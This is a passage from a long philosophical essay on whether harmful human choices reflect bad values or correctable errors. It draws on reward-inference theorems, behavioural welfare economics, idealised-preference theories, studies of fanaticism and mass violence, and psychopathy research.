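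Now suppose the evaluator also sees a fifth piece of code and does notice the hole in it. Say they give 3 points for valid code and take off 5 for a security hole. The code with the unnoticed hole gets 3, and the code with the noticed hole gets 3 − 5 = −2. If we know which hole the evaluator noticed, we can work out that they value a hole at −5 points, and correct the first rating from 3 to −2. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of inference works whenever the combinations of features the evaluator believes they have seen are varied enough to cover everything that could really happen. The evaluator can misjudge many examples, but has to notice every kind of problem at least some of the time.

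It is difficult to find out what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré point out that we could describe any evaluator as having beliefs about a single feature called "goodness", but we could use that description only if we already knew how good everything was. Their method therefore helps only if it is easier to find out what evaluators believe than what they value. They suggest using a large AI model to imitate the evaluator's understanding, perhaps by instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this idea preliminary and have not tested it.

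Their model also assumes that every faulty rating comes from a false belief. If an evaluator noticed the hole but was too tired to take off the points, someone using the model would infer that the evaluator either missed the hole or didn't mind holes.

### Why people agree about one another's mistakes

People constantly distinguish other people's mistakes from their wishes, and they often agree with each other when they do. This seems to count against the theorem. If an official turned pale on learning that an evacuation order had gone to the wrong district, for example, hardly anyone watching would think the official had wanted it to go there.

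Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. If people agree about one another's errors, they must share assumptions they couldn't have got from observation alone. The two call these assumptions normative because they are about which values a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

The pale official shows how easily we overlook such assumptions. Turning pale is also behaviour, so the planner that ignores all rewards can account for it too. We read it as horror because we assume that people are usually upset by outcomes they didn't want. Saying "I meant to send it to the other district" is behaviour as well. A person's whole policy includes everything they would say, so the theorem already allows for their explanations and apologies. These are useful because we assume that people often mean what they say.

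People's own experience is a better reason to trust many of these assumptions than the fact that they are shared or help people predict one another. People know what it is like to want one thing and do another, and it is reasonable to think that other people's minds work similarly, because they have similar brains and came about in the same way. Agreement isn't enough, because people could all share the same mistake. Predicting behaviour well isn't enough either, since Shah's network did so even though the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

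This reason is stronger for some assumptions than for others. Almost everyone has sent something to the wrong address and regretted it, but far fewer people have thought carefully about Allais's lotteries, and those who have still disagree. Someone who has never felt drawn to gambling may also be too confident that they know what a gambler really wants.

### Evidence from outside behaviour

Looking at how people reach their decisions might help separate their values from their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win his money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence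 that he will. In this situation, wanting to win and wanting to lose are exactly opposite reward functions, yet both lead her to call.

If we could see the procedure in Alice's head, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chances, and whether it made her call when she was likely to win or likely to lose. But we would have to know which parts of the procedure represented the cards, Bob's manner and the chance of winning. Steven Byrnes raised the same question in an online exchange when he asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless there was also some way to read beliefs, preferences and biases off the model.

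The research on wanting and enjoying drugs has the same limitation. It shows that the two are partly separate in the brain, but we still need an assumption to conclude that a craving isn't one of a person's values. That assumption is easier to defend with this evidence than if we knew only that the person keeps taking the drug.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on what we can infer from a record of someone's past. If two possible worlds would produce the same record but call for different actions, any method that uses only that record, however long, will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. The limit no longer applies if we can get a reliable statement of what the person wants, intervene to see how they respond, or justify excluding one of the worlds.

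We could tell the misinformed official from the callous one by giving both an accurate forecast that they believe. This works because we have already narrowed the possibilities to two fairly ordinary kinds of person. If we allowed every conceivable planner, we could always suppose that an official who then evacuated had a strange compulsion to obey forecasts and still cared nothing for the residents.

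The theorem therefore doesn't make the distinction between values and errors arbitrary. To infer almost anything from evidence, we have to exclude possibilities that the evidence alone can't exclude, and some exclusions are much better supported than others. For example, we have good reasons, from biology and our own experience, to reject the idea that people systematically pursue what they hate, but weaker reasons for thinking that what a person wants in the morning is closer to their values than what they want at night.

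But the theorem is a problem for anyone who wants to know how many bad decisions are due to bad values. A supporter of the strong claim can always explain a harmful choice by adding another bias to the planner, and an opponent can always add another unpleasant desire to the reward function. To prevent this, they would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an error, then check how much the answer changes under other reasonable assumptions. The misdirected evacuation order would count as an error under almost any of them. The estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use is much less secure, because if we took people's wishes at the moment of use as seriously as the limits they set the day before, we would have no reason to count any of that time as a mistake.

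## Whether error-free preferences exist to be recovered

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what an observer can find out about someone's values, but it leaves open whether there is always a definite answer. An official's values might not settle what the official would do without errors, in which case even an observer who could read the official's every thought could not say what that was.

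Suppose an official knows that the probability of a flood is 0.2, reasons well and always acts on the conclusion. A flood would cause residents losses of 100, and evacuating the town would cost 10. In a meeting room with a photograph of the last flood on the wall, the official counts the residents' losses at 60 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12 and the official evacuates the town. In an office with the accounts open on the desk, the official counts them at 40 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8 and the official does not evacuate. The official already knew everything in the photograph and the accounts. The correction test therefore has no single answer unless one of the two weights is an error.

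### Purifying preferences

Economists have the same difficulty whenever people's choices depend on something that seems irrelevant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives several examples. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were first given the mug and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12. In another, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. It seems irrational for the time of choosing to matter, but we can't tell from this whether the workers really preferred the healthy snack or the unhealthy one.

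Many behavioural economists respond by reconstructing what a person would have preferred without errors and treating that as the person's true preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's book *Nudge*, for example, comes very close to the correction test when it describes bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

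Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker developed a more exact method. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments conflict. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then replaces the patient's distorted weighting of probabilities and strong aversion to losses with the values that expected utility theory requires. The result is meant to show what the patient would have chosen without these biases.

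Infante and colleagues ask what error people are making when they make the usual choices in Allais's problem. These people behave as if a rise in probability from 99 to 100 per cent were larger than a rise from 10 to 11. But they don't believe it is larger, since the experimenter has just told them the probabilities and they could repeat them. Calling their choices a mistake assumes that they were trying to maximise expected utility and failed, and few people choose between lotteries that way.

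They don't object to a doctor using the method to get usable numbers from untidy answers. An economist mapping unemployment might likewise have to assign a single address to someone with two homes. That may be sensible, but the economist hasn't discovered where the person really lives.

### Joe in the cafeteria

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell gives the agent bad information, does its calculations badly and fails to carry out its decisions, so an economist who corrects for these faults can recover what the agent wanted. No economist believes this literally, but purification assumes that people could form consistent preferences if nothing interfered, and the economists who use it don't describe the reasoning that would produce those preferences.

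One might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. We therefore have little reason to assume that it could produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

Their main example is Joe, who takes either cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. If the facts showed that fruit was better for him overall, SuperReasoner would take the fruit wherever it was. But he might know exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and still find that nothing determined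 which mattered more. He would then feel Joe's inclination towards whichever was at the front and could follow it without breaking any rule of reasoning, so the choice could still depend on the display after all of Joe's errors were removed.

Even if a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner might comply by adopting a ranking arbitrarily. An imaginary person's arbitrary ranking tells us very little about what Joe already prefers.

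The argument shows only that error-free preferences need not exist, so they may still exist in some cases. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For instance, when energy suppliers sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, many households fail to find the cheapest. Hardly anyone wants to pay more for identical electricity, and the tariffs can be ranked by the size of the bill, whatever the customer thinks of them. Cake and fruit have no such external ranking. An evacuation decision partly resembles both cases, because the number of people in danger is a fact, but that fact doesn't determine how much the official cares about them.

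### Regret in front of the mirror

Hausman replied that we can often identify a person's purified preference without supposing an inner agent, by using what we know about the whole person. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can reasonably conclude that his health and appearance matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets. Hausman also regards preferences as evidence of what is good for someone, not as what makes it good, so he doesn't need them to be a perfect guide.

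*'On the Econ within'*, the rejoinder by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), adds some detail about Joe's life. He cares about his health, but he also cares about small pleasures. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but thinks there should be room for spontaneity. When he isn't hungry and is looking at his waistline in a mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had been in the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. We could ask him which setting brings out his true self, but his answer might also depend on where he was when we asked.

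This is a problem for using regret as a test of error, as Aristotle's account suggests we might, because a person can regret either choice, depending on when they look back. Still, Infante and colleagues had to change Hausman's example to get this result. If Joe regretted eating the cake in nearly every setting, including when he was hungry, calling it a mistake would be much more natural. The official who kept putting off the evacuation order is probably like that, since it is hard to imagine a setting in which they would be glad to have avoided a phone call when the town was lost as a result. Neither side has answered the empirical question of how many ordinary choices are like Hausman's version of Joe and how many are like Infante and colleagues' version.

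### More than one way to be consistent

Some later defenders of purification don't assume that a person contains a consistent inner agent. They rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how the person came to have them. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and knows that the choice is up to him, then rationality requires him to intend to choose the fruit. If he intends to take the cake instead, he is inconsistent, and his purified preferences are those of the most similar possible Joe who is consistent.

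However, more than one consistent version of Joe may be equally similar to him. He could become consistent by giving up either the cake or his intention to stay healthy, and each involves one change. A defender can break the tie with other evidence about what is good for people, such as the fact that health usually is. That makes sense for an economist who wants to know what would benefit Joe, but it is less helpful for finding out what someone values. Suppose an official intends to protect both the residents and the budget, but can't do both. If we break the tie by appealing to what a decent person would do, we will conclude that the official is decent because we assumed it.

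Johanna Thoma, a philosopher of economics, argues that such gaps are common. In *The precision fallacy* (2026), she gives the example of someone choosing between three flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

A person who prefers whichever flat is better on more counts will prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. These preferences form a cycle, so expected utility theory requires at least one of them to change. Reversing the first makes C the top choice, reversing the second makes it D, and reversing the third makes it E. If the person has no settled view about how much size matters compared with the commute, nothing in their existing attitudes determines which preference should change.

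Even a single desire can leave some preferences unsettled. A row of flats might differ only in their fixtures, from very tacky to very tasteful, with one door handle changed from each flat to the next. A person might see no difference in taste between any two neighbouring flats but strongly prefer the last flat to the first. To be consistent, they must prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere along the row, although their taste doesn't distinguish between the two.

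Thoma grants that people ought to have precise and consistent preferences, but it is a fallacy to conclude that they already have such preferences and that we can measure them. Someone who ought to settle on a preference may not have done so yet. She adds that economists who choose these preferences for other people tend to favour the healthier snack or a neutral attitude to risk, and are then no longer simply deferring to what those people want.

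One way to avoid this is to accept that some comparisons have no answer. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel discard choices that are clearly mistaken, then count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Infante and colleagues find the resulting advice unhelpful when choices vary a lot. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) defends the approach because, when it leaves two options unranked, the person's desires may not settle which is better.

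The example of the official with two rooms shows what we can still learn from this approach. When the official counts the residents' losses at 40 per cent, evacuation is worthwhile if the probability of a flood is above 10/40 = 0.25. At 60 per cent, it is worthwhile above 10/60, or about 0.17. The official therefore evacuates in both rooms if the probability is above 0.25 and in neither if it is below 0.17. The room affects the decision only between those two values. Someone who gave the residents full weight would evacuate at any probability above 0.1, so at a probability of 0.15 the official fails the residents in both rooms. That failure belongs in the residue, even though there is no exact number for how much the official values them.

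### The impossibility result

In *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022) describe their conclusion as an impossibility result about principles that economists use to infer what is good for people from what they choose. They define "context" as anything that influences a choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to the person's good, such as the order of dishes on a counter. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) state the principles as four axioms in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*.

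| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option can be better for a person only if they would choose it in some context, and must be better if they would choose it in every context |
| Choice context-independence | The person makes the same choice in every context |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for the person is the same in every context |
| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, what is better for the person is whatever they choose there |

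The second axiom is about behaviour, while the others are about what is good for the person. If the second is true, all four are consistent with each other. If a person always chooses fruit over cake, the first axiom implies that fruit is better for them. Fruit is then better in every context and is always what they choose, so the third and fourth axioms hold as well.

If the person's choice changes with the context, the last two axioms conflict. Suppose Joe chooses cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when it is at the back. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him in the first case and fruit in the second, but normative context-independence implies that moving the cake can't change which option is better. The first axiom doesn't resolve the conflict, because Joe chooses each option in some context. An economist who wants to find one true preference therefore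 has to give up consumer sovereignty and justify choosing between the contexts on other grounds.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest using the theory of collective choice to study this problem. For instance, we might treat a person's contexts as voters and let the majority decide, but the majority's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B to C in the morning, B to C to A in the afternoon, and C to A to B in the evening. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each at two of the three times. No option wins overall, even though the person's ranking is consistent at each time.

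The 2022 abstract concludes only that a general strategy for finding true preferences "might be impossible". The axioms don't rule out finding them in particular cases. If Joe chose the cake because a label wrongly described it as sugar-free, we would have a good reason to disregard that choice.

A later article, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2025), proposes replacing consumer sovereignty with "consumer autonomy", which defers to people's choices only if they know what is influencing them. We could tell the official how the photograph affects their judgment and see whether they reject either weight. They might call the photograph manipulative, or a useful reminder of what floods are like.

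### What a fully informed person would want

The second reply is that the photograph gives the official information, or at least helps the official take it in. Some philosophers have built this into their definition of a person's good. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers all the relevant facts. By that standard, the official's higher weight looks better informed. But vivid repetition can dull people's feelings. After watching footage of a hundred floods, one official might care much more about the residents and another might hardly react, though both know the same facts.

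Thoma points out a simpler problem with asking what someone would want if they knew everything. A person who had all the available information might no longer want to read or learn, but that doesn't show that an ignorant person has no interest in learning. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids this problem by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. In the same way, someone who knew everything could still want their ignorant self to read.

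David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one person could be informed about every life they might lead. Knowing what a life is like includes knowing how it feels from the inside, and for some lives that feeling depends on not having known others. A person who had already lived in a big city couldn't experience an Amish life the way someone who had never known anything else would. We could imagine wiping their memory before each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but it isn't clear how anyone would react to that, or that they would react in only one way. Sobel also worries that the informed self might decide the actual self's life wasn't worth living, as we might decide about our own life after severe brain damage.

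Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what a person can appreciate depends on their character. A timid person might have to become bold to understand the appeal of a daring life, and might then no longer understand the appeal of a quiet one. If full information requires changes this large, the actual person can reasonably ask why they should accept the judgment of someone so different.

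These objections are strongest when we ask about whole lives. The correction test often requires only a small correction. The misinformed official, for example, needs to learn only that the probability of a flood is 0.2 instead of 0.05, which won't change their personality. The test is less reliable when we ask what someone would want for the distant future, or for a society unlike any they have known, because they may have to develop new attitudes before they can have a view.

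In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith discusses how much a person's idealised values depend on the method of idealisation. A person could reflect for a week or a thousand years, hear the same arguments in different orders, and allow smaller or larger changes to their mind. These procedures might lead to different values, and no fact seems to make one of them right. We could let the person choose a procedure, but their choice might depend on how they made it, just as Joe's view of his true self might depend on whether he was hungry. Carlsmith argues that, at some point, people may have to decide what to care about rather than try to discover what an ideal version of themselves would say.

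The choice of procedure doesn't matter when every reasonable procedure gives the same result. If an official would decide to evacuate after either a week or a year of reflection, regardless of which arguments came first, we don't need to decide which procedure is correct. But someone who claims that nearly all human cruelty would disappear under ideal reflection needs to say which procedures they mean, because some, such as Ozy's, which includes perfect empathy, would change people's values as well as their beliefs.

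### Losing the object of a value

Correcting a purely factual belief can leave a person without the thing they cared about most. Suppose a woman has organised her life around serving a god, then comes to believe, correctly, that the god doesn't exist, and stops praying and fasting. Did she correct a factual error, or did her values change?

If she prayed in order to get into heaven, her case is like Hume's example of the fruit. She wanted a good afterlife and stopped praying when she found that prayer wouldn't bring it about, so her values needn't have changed.

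But perhaps she loved the god for its own sake. We can still describe the change as factual if we treat her values as U in the formula from the beginning. Suppose an outcome is worth 100 to her if the god is pleased and 0 if not, plus up to 5 for everything else she cares about. Once she gives the god's existence a probability of zero, she expects no action to earn the 100, so her choices depend entirely on the 5. U hasn't changed, but the part of it that used to guide nearly all her choices no longer affects them.

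This description works only if U already contained something definite about a world without the god. She may never have considered such a world. She was honest because her god commanded it, and would have found it strange to be asked whether honesty mattered otherwise. After losing her faith she may go on being honest, devote herself to politics, or conclude for a while that nothing matters. If her earlier attitudes didn't determine which, then she gave up a factual belief, but what she came to care about afterwards was a new value. Her prediction beforehand doesn't settle whether they did, since some believers say that everything would be permitted without God, then lose their faith and behave much as they did before.

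Wei Dai describes a robot with a version of this problem in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012). The robot's goal is to collect spare change, and its picture of the world contains objects such as coins. Someone replaces that picture with one based on particle physics, which does not include coins, so the goal no longer refers to anything. The obvious repair is to specify which arrangements of particles are coins. Similarly, a person who learned that water is H₂O would still want a drink, because the new description still picks out water. The woman has no comparable repair, because nothing in her new picture of the world corresponds to the god.

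The correction test can still give a useful answer in cases like hers. An inquisitor who tortures heretics only because he believes it will save them from eternal fire would have no reason to torture anyone if he stopped believing in the fire. We can attribute the torture to a false belief without knowing what he would do instead. To show that a harmful choice isn't part of the residue, we need only establish that the person wouldn't make it after correction.

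### Whether decisions have separate parts

In *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture proposes a more radical view, that beliefs, values and ways of deciding are entangled and don't exist independently. Its first example is that people resist evidence that threatens their political values. The usual model gives a person a set of beliefs, a set of values and a rule for acting on them, and treats this resistance as noise. But people have many biases, and each needs another correction to the model. Conjecture suspects that a model needing so many corrections is wrong from the start.

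In the essay's example, someone proposes building a new tool, and a colleague asks who would use it and whether there is a better way to make it. These are factual questions, but the person likes the idea because it is their own, so the questions feel like an attack. With some effort, they can separate how they feel about the idea from what they think the tool would do, and then take the criticism seriously. According to the essay, people have to create clear beliefs and values in this way, and the results will be consistent only locally, so they may still conflict with whatever drives the rest of the person's behaviour.

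The number of corrections for bias is a weak reason to reject a model of error-free preferences. A model of a falling leaf also needs many corrections, for air resistance, gusts and the leaf's shape, but gravity still acts on the leaf. Researchers would have a stronger reason to doubt the model if they had to invent a new bias for every choice, but they don't, because some biases appear in many different settings.

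Beliefs and values can influence each other and still be distinct, just as the temperature and pressure of the gas in a sealed tank affect each other but are different quantities. When a partisan rejects an accurate news report because it is unwelcome, the partisan's belief depends on a desire, and we can describe what happened only by distinguishing the two.

A more persuasive claim is that people often have no clear beliefs or values until they make the effort to form them. This fits Thoma's flat-hunter, who has no exact rate of exchange between space and commuting time, and Joe, who may have no settled preference between cake and fruit. It probably applies to beliefs as well. Many residents of a river town have never put a number on the risk of a flood, and if an interviewer asks for one, they will make it up on the spot. That number may then influence what they do.

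The essay concedes that the usual model "works to some degree", and some cases from earlier sections show where. The official who sent the evacuation order to the wrong district would have corrected the address at once, whatever else was on their mind. The men in Riyadh were more willing to help their wives find work once they knew what other men really thought. In both cases, one could correct a single, definite error and leave the rest of the person much the same. The model also works for the households on expensive tariffs, because nothing else they care about gives them a reason to pay more for the same electricity.

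Recovering an error-free preference works less well when a choice is closely balanced by the person's own standards, even if the stakes are enormous. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, the gamble saves 200 people on average, as many as the certain option. People swayed by the wording may have had no settled preference for it to distort. But if the certain option had saved 500 people, or only 5, few would have needed the wording to choose.

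## Harmful values that survive correction

The strong claim implies that people like the official who knowingly discounts the residents' losses are rare. To show that they aren't, we would need to find people who knowingly do serious harm and would do it again after thinking it over calmly. Nobody has corrected all the faults in a person's beliefs, reasoning and willpower and then watched what they did, so the evidence comes from cases in which some of these faults seem unlikely to explain the harm.

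### Fanaticism and mass killing

The worst things people have done to one another are an obvious place to look for harmful values that survive correction. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), Althaus and colleagues define a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain about both facts and morals, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win, including brutal violence. Each trait comes in degrees, and they think the most dangerous fanatics have a great deal of all three.

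One analysis covers episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 500,000 people. Together, they killed about 253 million. The analysis attributes 174 million of these deaths (69 per cent) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16 per cent) to non-fanatical ones. It considers fanaticism a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which it attributes mainly to great-power rivalry and greed, respectively. It notes that it was not written by historians, that many of its classifications are debatable, and that political and economic instability also contributed.

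These figures don't measure how much human harm comes from bad values. The count leaves out deaths the authors consider unintended, such as the roughly 30 million in the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which they blame on delusional theories of agriculture. They focus on intended deaths because these reveal more about what people want for its own sake. That makes sense for their purpose, but it excludes one of the largest harms that false beliefs have ever caused. Their definition of fanaticism also includes absolute certainty about a dogma, which is a fault of belief, so a killing by fanatics may be due to false beliefs, hatred or both.

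Heinrich Himmler shows how hard it can be to separate faulty values from faulty beliefs. In October 1943, he spoke to SS generals in Posen about the extermination of the Jews and what it was like to see a thousand corpses lying together, so he knew what he was doing. But he also said that Germans had a duty to kill a people who wanted to kill them. This was false, and a supporter of the strong claim could argue that the killing might have seemed pointless to him if he had known that. But anyone who gave Jewish lives even a little weight would have wanted very good evidence before killing children, and Himmler had none. His belief looks much more like the official's convenient doubts about the engineers' report than like an honest mistake.

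One reader of the essay objected that the Mongols killed vast numbers of people without thinking them evil, because they wanted an empire and had a superior way of fighting. The reader concluded that imbalances of power are more dangerous than fanaticism. The reply was that wars are more likely between well-matched opponents, and that the values of whoever is strongest matter most. The Mongols are at least as difficult a case for the strong claim as the Nazis. Superior cavalry explains how a conqueror could kill the people of a city, but not why he was willing to. If he wanted their land and knew they were harmless, he didn't need a false belief about them to kill them.

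### A survey about hell

Althaus and his colleagues also looked for extreme wishes among ordinary people. They surveyed 3,082 adults online in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and met a few other conditions. Participants rated their agreement with three statements. One was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The other two were about a system that would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.

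Participants counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they rated their agreement with a statement at least 5 out of 7, chose "Forever" from 11 options when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of all people deserve such pain forever.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
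| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The additional questions made a large difference. In Pakistan, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions.

Wei Dai doubted the quality of the data. In one table, a quarter of the Chinese participants seemed to think that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain, and he suspected that many had answered at random. A co-author replied that the table included people the team had excluded from the analysis. Among those they kept, a quarter of the Chinese participants had put the figure at 10 per cent or more. Dai answered that if the Chinese participants had been so much less careful to begin with, the remaining answers were probably less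 reliable too. He suggested estimating people's carelessness from the time they took over each question.

Clare Harris, who had analysed the survey, replied that they hadn't recorded those times. She added that someone answering at random would be very unlikely to meet all three conditions, and that dropping the attention checks made little difference to the share who did. We can check the first point. A person clicking at random would agree that we should create hell with a probability of 3/7 and choose "Forever" with a probability of 1/11. They would almost certainly give a figure of at least 1 per cent, so the probability of meeting all three conditions is about

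3/7 × 1/11 = 0.04.

Random clicking therefore can't explain results of 19 to 25 per cent. But careless people don't always click at random. "Forever" was the last option on the list, so someone who tended to agree with statements and pick the most extreme answer could easily meet the conditions without thinking about eternity. The paper also suggests that some participants may have read the questions as asking whether they were for or against evil people. The American and British results seem more trustworthy than the others, particularly those from Pakistan, where only 13 per cent of participants passed the checks.

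Even a careful answer wouldn't show that the wish would survive correction. To respond to the statement about hell, participants have to suppose that hell doesn't exist, which sets aside one important belief, but they may also have believed that the threat of hell would prevent terrible crimes. We could test this by asking whether they would still want a hell that nobody on earth knew about. A participant may also have been unable to imagine "forever", just as people may be unable to imagine 200,000 birds. If someone would beg for the punishment to stop after watching it for a week, they don't really want it to last forever.

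### What a fanatic would want after learning the truth

Some people hope to make powerful AI safe by having it do what its users would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish they were. Althaus and his colleagues doubt that this would help if the user were a fanatic, because many fanatics want most of all to be proved right and try to change the world when it doesn't fit their beliefs. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. A fanatic who became more like the person they wished they were might become more zealous.

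In one thought experiment, the leader of a theocracy obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040, after having thousands of people tortured and executed. If he learned the truth, he would discover that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. The question is whether an AI that had his interests at heart would tell him, or would spare him by reshaping the world to match his beliefs.

This is a good argument against letting fanatics decide how an AI should correct them, but it doesn't show what they would want if they were corrected. The correction test supplies true beliefs whether or not the person would welcome them, and dogmas are full of factual claims, such as that God dictated a book or that class enemies are sabotaging the harvest. A fanatic who stopped believing these things might have no reason to go on hurting people, just as an inquisitor who tortures heretics to save them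 from eternal fire might have no reason to continue if he stopped believing in hell. The authors accept that many fanatics are capable of reform. They also think that some might agree to a neutral way of learning more, because people who are certain they are right should expect more knowledge to prove it.

A fanatic's attitudes may outlast the beliefs that first supported them. After the Second World War, American occupation authorities regularly asked Germans whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. An average of 47 per cent chose the second answer in surveys between November 1945 and December 1946, and the figure had risen to 55 per cent by August 1947. Some of these people were probably thinking of jobs and order, or didn't believe what they had heard about the camps. Still, defeat and the news of the camps changed far fewer minds than we would expect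 if support for Nazism had depended mainly on a few false predictions.

Wanting to be proved right can also be a faulty value, as it would be if the theocrat suspected he was wrong but let the torture continue rather than find out.

### Knowing and not caring

Fanatics have so many false beliefs that we can't easily see what they would want without them. Psychopathy may be more revealing, because people who have it needn't believe anything unusual about the world. It is a personality disorder that involves dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt.

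In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch psychiatric centre, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. In typical dilemmas, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to divert it towards one person or to push a man in front of it. All three groups were less willing to cause harm by physical contact than from a distance, with no significant difference between them. A stressful test raised the stress hormone cortisol in the healthy men and the other offenders, but not significantly in the psychopathic offenders. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it.

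If that is correct, psychopaths are much like the official who discounts the residents. But 14 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. In eight of the eleven dilemmas where physically harming someone would benefit others, the psychopathic offenders were more willing to do it than the comparison groups, though the answers varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. Participants were also asked whether they would do it, so they were predicting their own behaviour rather than judging whether it would be right. If people knew an act was wrong and didn't care, we would expect the result stated in the title of another study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*.

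Other research has found small differences in judgment. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, so it accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in either. The unusual answers mostly showed a greater willingness to sacrifice one person to save several. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that this could mean caring more about the people saved or caring less about harming the one sacrificed, and that caring less about the harm is far more plausible in psychopaths.

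Gawronski's method separates these with four versions of each dilemma, which vary whether the action does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. A paper quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology used this method and found that people with strong psychopathic traits differed substantially from others, especially in how closely they followed moral norms. The paper disputes a 2020 review by Larsen and colleagues that found no consistent deficit in psychopaths' moral judgment.

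An older test asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three can usually see that a teacher could permit talking in class but couldn't make it all right to hit someone. *Psychopaths and blame* describes a study by the psychologist James Blair in which a small sample of psychopaths tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, even with permission. They may not have understood the difference, or they may have been trying to sound reformed. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed the advantage of condemning everything by telling 109 prisoners that most people would consider exactly half of the acts wrong even without a rule. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts.

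This dispute matters less to the strong claim than it seems to. A man may rob someone because he doesn't care that it is wrong or because he sees nothing wrong with it. In either case, he may know exactly what the robbery will do to the victim, and so have made no factual error about the consequences that better information would correct.

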